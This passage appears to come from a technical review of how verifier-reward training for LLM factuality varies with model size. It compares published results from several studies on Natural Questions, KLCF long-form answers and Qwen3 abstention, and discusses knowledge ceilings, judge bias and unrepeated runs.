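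The results for frontier models are a poor guide to the smaller models used in most factuality experiments. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had not encoded 23 per cent of the facts, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the strongest models. Among the Gemma models, the share of facts encoded but not recalled reached 40 per cent without reasoning and 33 per cent with it. Training could therefore help a Gemma model of that size recall many facts it already stores, but better recall could not supply the many facts it lacks.

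## Results by model size, from 4 to 72 billion parameters

Larger models usually store more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had not encoded 85 per cent of the facts tested, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. If verifier-reward training only helps a model use the facts it has, a larger model should score higher after training than a smaller one. Most of the evidence comes from four groups that each trained models of two or more sizes.

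| Experiment | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Basis of the reward | Claim verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7, 14, 32, 72 and a different design with 30 | Match between a short answer and the known one | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 and 30 | Known answer appears in the response | No |
| Li and colleagues, KLCF | 7, 14, 32 | Checklist and truthfulness score | Only before training, to build the checklists and train the truthfulness model |
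| Chen, Asai and colleagues, contradiction check | 4 and 8 | No retrieved page contradicts the answer | No, the check covers the answer as a whole |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, VeriScore reward | 4 and 8 | Share of claims with support | Yes |

Only the VeriScore runs in this table used a claim verifier during training at more than one model size. Li and colleagues also trained with a FActScore reward, which checks each claim against documents, but only at 14 billion parameters. The results at 72 billion come from short questions with known answers, so they show what better recall can do for a large model but are only indirect evidence about claim verifiers.

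No published study seems to have trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters online using verdicts on its claims. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to be more factual, but offline, from preference pairs.

The time needed to check claims does not explain this gap. Li and colleagues report that a training step with a FActScore reward takes 1,141 seconds, of which 1,056 are spent checking claims and 85 writing the answers and updating the model. If a larger model took five times as long to write answers and update, the whole step would be only about 30 per cent longer, though it would need much more memory.

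### Short questions from 7 to 72 billion

Yang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same settings on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and tested them on 3,300 questions about other facts. They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In the table, "errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of wrong answers before training.

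| Natural Questions | Before | After | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 34.12% | 12.70 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.24% | 41.88% | 16.64 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.94% | 42.06% | 14.12 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.64% | 49.61% | 14.97 | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.42% | 43.58% | 12.16 | 18% |

The trained 7B model answered 1,126 questions correctly and the untrained 72B model answered 1,143, so training improved the 7B model about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Training also raised the 72B model's score, to 1,637. It did not narrow the gap between the smallest and largest models, which was 13.2 points before training and 15.5 after.

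The gain shows no clear trend with model size. A straight line fitted to the four Qwen2.5 gains rises by 1.1 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 2.5. With only four data points, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 12, so there could still be a real trend in either direction.

The trained models do not improve evenly with size either. Accuracy after training rose 7.8 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters, 0.2 points (six questions) from 14 to 32 billion, and 7.6 points from 32 to 72 billion. Perhaps the 14B run went unusually well or the 32B run unusually badly. Yang and colleagues report one run per size, so they don't directly measure how much repeated runs would differ, but their comparison of two algorithms gives a rough idea. When they replaced GRPO with PPO, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.6 points lower,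 while the Llama and OLMo models changed by 0.2 points or less. The choice of test questions adds a sampling error of about 1.7 points either way to each accuracy figure.

Models of the same size from different families differ as much as Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gain was 12.7 points for Qwen, 14.1 for OLMo and 16.2 for Llama. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B both before training (30.15 per cent) and after it (46.39 per cent). The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can do after training. A model's earlier training, including the text it was trained on, must matter at least as much.

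Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gain in their larger model. After training on rare facts, Qwen3-8B recalled 10.1 per cent of the frequent facts it had previously missed (21 of 208 questions, 95 per cent interval 6.7 to 14.9), and Qwen3-30B-A3B recalled 7.05 per cent (consistent with 11 of 156, interval 4.0 to 12.2). The intervals overlap widely.

The two tests also used different questions, because each included only questions its model had missed. If the larger model already recalled more of the easy facts, its remaining failures would be harder to fix, and its gain would look smaller even if training helped it just as much. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate by a search, and the larger model's rate was more than 12 times as high.

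### Long answers from 7 to 32 billion

Li and colleagues applied KLCF to three sizes of pretrained Qwen2.5, using a checklist drawn from each model's own answers. "Errors removed" here means the fall in the share of unsupported claims, divided by that share before training.

| KLCF | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: precision | 36.6% → 55.0% | 46.8% → 61.2% | 40.0% → 59.3% |
| Gain in points | 18.4 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
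| Errors removed | 29% | 27% | 32% |
| LongFact: coverage | 0.522 → 0.724 | 0.614 → 0.776 | 0.531 → 0.784 |
| Gain | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.253 |
| Share of missing coverage recovered | 42% | 42% | 54% |
| Factory: precision | 26.7% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 35.0% | 31.8% → 43.4% |
| Gain in points | 3.4 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Errors removed | 5% | 7% | 17% |

The gains follow a different pattern on each test. On biographies and on LongFact coverage, the 14B model gained least. On Factory's hard questions, the gain grew with size. On LongWiki it shrank, with precision rising by 12.8, 11.7 and 7.9 points as the models got larger. (The paper also gives 31.4 per cent as the 14B model's starting precision on Factory, which would reduce its gain there to 3.6 points.)

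Before training, the 32B model was less precise than the 14B model on biographies (40.0 against 46.8 per cent) and covered less on LongFact. The larger model is very unlikely to have stored fewer facts. Pretrained models have not been trained to answer questions, and here they worked from ten examples in the prompt, so their scores partly reflect how they responded to those examples. The starting scores therefore depend on how much of its knowledge a model expresses as well as how much it has. A large gain from a low starting score may mean only that the model had been answering badly.

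The data from the checklist stage are a better guide to what each model could already produce. Across eight sampled answers per question, the 7B model produced an average of 34.8 supported claims, the 14B model 38.3 and the 32B model 37.2. About 73 per cent of the 7B model's claims were supported, compared with 80 per cent for each of the other two. By this measure, the 14B and 32B models could readily produce about the same amount of knowledge. The fine-tuned truthfulness models were also about equally good at recognizing true claims, with accuracies of 81.9, 83.5 and 83.3 per cent, although each size had its own set of test claims.

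After training, however, the 32B model did better than the 14B model on the two harder sets. The kind of advantage differed between the sets, based on approximate claims per answer calculated from coverage and precision.

| Supported / unsupported claims per answer | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, before | 13 / 36 | 15 / 35 | 15 / 32 |
| Factory, after | 17 / 38 | 19 / 35 | 20 / 26 |
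| LongWiki, before | 17 / 30 | 21 / 27 | 21 / 26 |
| LongWiki, after | 20 / 21 | 22 / 18 | 26 / 23 |

On Factory, all three models added four or five supported claims, but only the 32B model made fewer unsupported ones. On LongWiki, the trained 32B model wrote about nine more claims than the trained 14B model, and only about 45 per cent of the extra claims had support. The extra claims gave the 32B model higher coverage but slightly lower precision. These differences may reflect how each run balanced writing more against making fewer errors. Each difference is based on one run and 250 prompts.

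### Whether small models gain more

Smaller models make more false claims, so they might benefit most from training to leave out doubtful ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the same two rewards, which allows a test of this. The long-answer figures are averages over two tests, biographies and WildHallucination.

| | 4B: before | 4B: contradiction check | 4B: VeriScore reward | 8B: before | 8B: contradiction check | 8B: VeriScore reward |
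|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: unsupported claims | 66.2% | 37.7% | 46.9% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| PopQA: wrong answers, may abstain | 82.2% | 46.6% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| PopQA: forced-answer accuracy | 16.4% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| GPQA: forced-answer accuracy | 44.2% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 47.7% |

The next table gives the fall in errors for each reward, in points and as a share of the errors before training.

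| Fall in errors | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, contradiction check | 28.5 points (43%) | 24.4 points (39%) |
| Long answers, VeriScore reward | 19.3 points (29%) | 21.3 points (34%) |
| PopQA, contradiction check | 35.6 points (43%) | 44.4 points (62%) |
| PopQA, VeriScore reward | 9.2 points (11%) | 27.6 points (39%) |

The larger model removed more errors than the smaller one in three of the four comparisons, even though it started with fewer. The smaller model improved more in the fourth, which used long answers and the contradiction check.

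A difference in the KL penalty could account for this. Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty three times as strong for the 4B model as for the 8B model. If the VeriScore runs used these penalties, the 8B model would have changed more, both for better and for worse, as it did. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 12.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the 4B model. A weaker penalty would also make it easier for the 8B model to replace answers with "I don't know". The experiment cannot separate the effects of size and the penalty.

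Training with the contradiction check brought the two models to almost the same precision on long answers, 62.3 and 62.5 per cent, but did not narrow the gap in their forced-answer accuracy on PopQA. The 4B model was 3.8 points below the 8B model before training and 4.2 points below it afterwards.

The KLCF biography results suggest a simpler pattern, in which the gain depends on the starting error rate and size matters only through that rate. The 7B model started with 63.4 per cent of its claims unsupported and gained 18.4 points, the 32B model started at 60.0 per cent and gained 19.3, and the 14B model started at 53.2 per cent and gained 14.4. The two models with the highest starting error rates, the smallest and the largest, gained the most. Chance would produce some of this pattern too, because a model whose starting score is low by bad luck tends to improve when tested again.

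On Natural Questions, where the models had to answer, the 7B model had the highest starting error rate of the four Qwen2.5 models but gained the least. This would be expected if it stored fewer of the right answers.

The coverage results in *Only Say What You Know* also depended more on model family than on size. The Llama models gained 10 to 13 points, while the Qwen models changed by −3 to +1 points. Within each family, the larger model did only 1 to 4 points better than the smaller one.

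### From size to the knowledge ceiling

Accuracy after training gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge ceiling, because longer or better training might have raised accuracy further. Inferring the ceiling requires splitting accuracy into the share of facts the model stores and the share of those facts it gives when asked. The Natural Questions results do not determine either share. The table shows two invented ways to split the same published accuracies.

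| | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: facts stored | 43% | 62% |
| Stored facts given, before → after training | 50% → 79% | 56% → 80% |
| Case B: facts stored | 65% | 65% |
| Stored facts given, before → after training | 33% → 52% | 53% → 76% |

In case A the larger model has a higher ceiling, and training has brought each model about four-fifths of the way to its own. In case B the ceilings are equal, but the larger model is better at finding what it stores, and more effective training could let the 7B model match it. Case A is more plausible, because the Gemma 3 results show that small models fail to encode many facts that larger ones do. But those results come from a different model family and a different test, and the truth could lie between the two cases.

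Pass@k for each model size would help distinguish case A from case B. In case A, the untrained 72B model should stay well ahead of the untrained 7B model however many samples each writes. In case B, their pass@k curves should converge as k grows. Yang and colleagues report these curves only for their three small models, which isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Lucky guesses would complicate the comparison, because a larger model is probably also better at guessing.

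A second test would be to train larger models on SimpleQA. No model with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved on this benchmark under any training method, and Yang and colleagues ran their larger models only on Natural Questions. If the small models failed because they store few of these facts, larger models should improve at some size. If training still had no effect at 72 billion parameters, the sparse rewards would be the more likely cause.

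Prompting gives some evidence that larger models know more facts that they fail to state. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on PopQA with a prompt that asked only for the answer, and then with one that told them to recall related facts first. Accuracy rose from 20.5 to 26.2 per cent at 8 billion parameters, from 23.1 to 30.2 at 30 billion, and from 42.9 to 54.1 at 235 billion. Each model gave between a quarter and a third more correct answers, so the number of facts it had failed to state grew roughly in proportion to the number it had stated. Better recall would then add more percentage points to a larger model's accuracy. The gains on Natural Questions were not proportional in this way, as training gave the 7B model 59 per cent more correct answers and the 72B model 43 per cent more.

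Another possible explanation for the nearly constant gain on Natural Questions is that training partly taught the models to answer in a form the judge accepts. That part of the gain would not depend on how much a model stores, so it could be similar at every size. Nobody has separated this part of the gain from the rest for the larger models.

In long answers, the reward can limit coverage before the model's knowledge does. After KLCF training, the 14B and 32B models had almost the same coverage scores on LongFact (0.776 and 0.784), equivalent to about 50 supported claims per answer. KLCF's reward starts to fall once an answer exceeds 850 tokens, and the 14B model's answers had settled at about 700, so a model that knew more might not have had room to include it. The coverage score also stops rising at 64 supported claims. The similar scores could therefore come from the length limit and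 the scoring rule, even if the larger model knows much more.

### What else changes with size

Besides the KL penalty, the choice of judge may affect some model sizes more than others. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge for both training and testing, and it was also the starting model for their largest run. The judge is given the correct answer, so it doesn't need to know the fact, but it does need to recognize different wordings. It may do this more easily with answers from a model identical to itself, which would raise the 72B model's starting score and make its gain look smaller.

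A check in the same paper shows how much the choice of judge matters. People and six language models graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after.

| Judge | Accepted before | Accepted after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
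| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

The gain ranges from 6 to 14 points depending on the judge, a wider range than the 12.7 to 16.6 points across the four sizes of Qwen2.5. The samples are small. The ranking of sizes would be reliable if the judge made the same mistakes at every size, but the check, which covered answers from Qwen and Llama models, does not break the results down by size.

The 72B run may also have trained only some of the model's weights, in which case it would not be strictly comparable with the smaller runs. At two bytes per parameter, a 72B model takes up about 144 gigabytes. Full training normally needs another 144 for the gradients, 288 for the optimizer's running averages, and 144 for a copy of the starting model, for a total of about 720. Yang and colleagues used eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total. They may instead have trained all the weights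 and kept some of this data in ordinary memory, which would affect only speed.

For KLCF, Li and colleagues trained a separate truthfulness model for each model size, but at every size they used fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to extract claims and compare answers with the checklist. These were larger than the 7B model they helped to train and smaller than the 32B one. The checklist comparison was right on 73 of 81 English test questions, so about one verdict in ten may be wrong. A larger trained model might exploit such mistakes more easily, but this can't be checked from the published results. The final judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was larger than every model it assessed.

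No runs were repeated, which affects every comparison. If the scatter of the four Qwen2.5 gains around the fitted line is typical of the variation between runs, it would take about six runs at each of the four sizes to show a trend of 3 points per tenfold increase in size.
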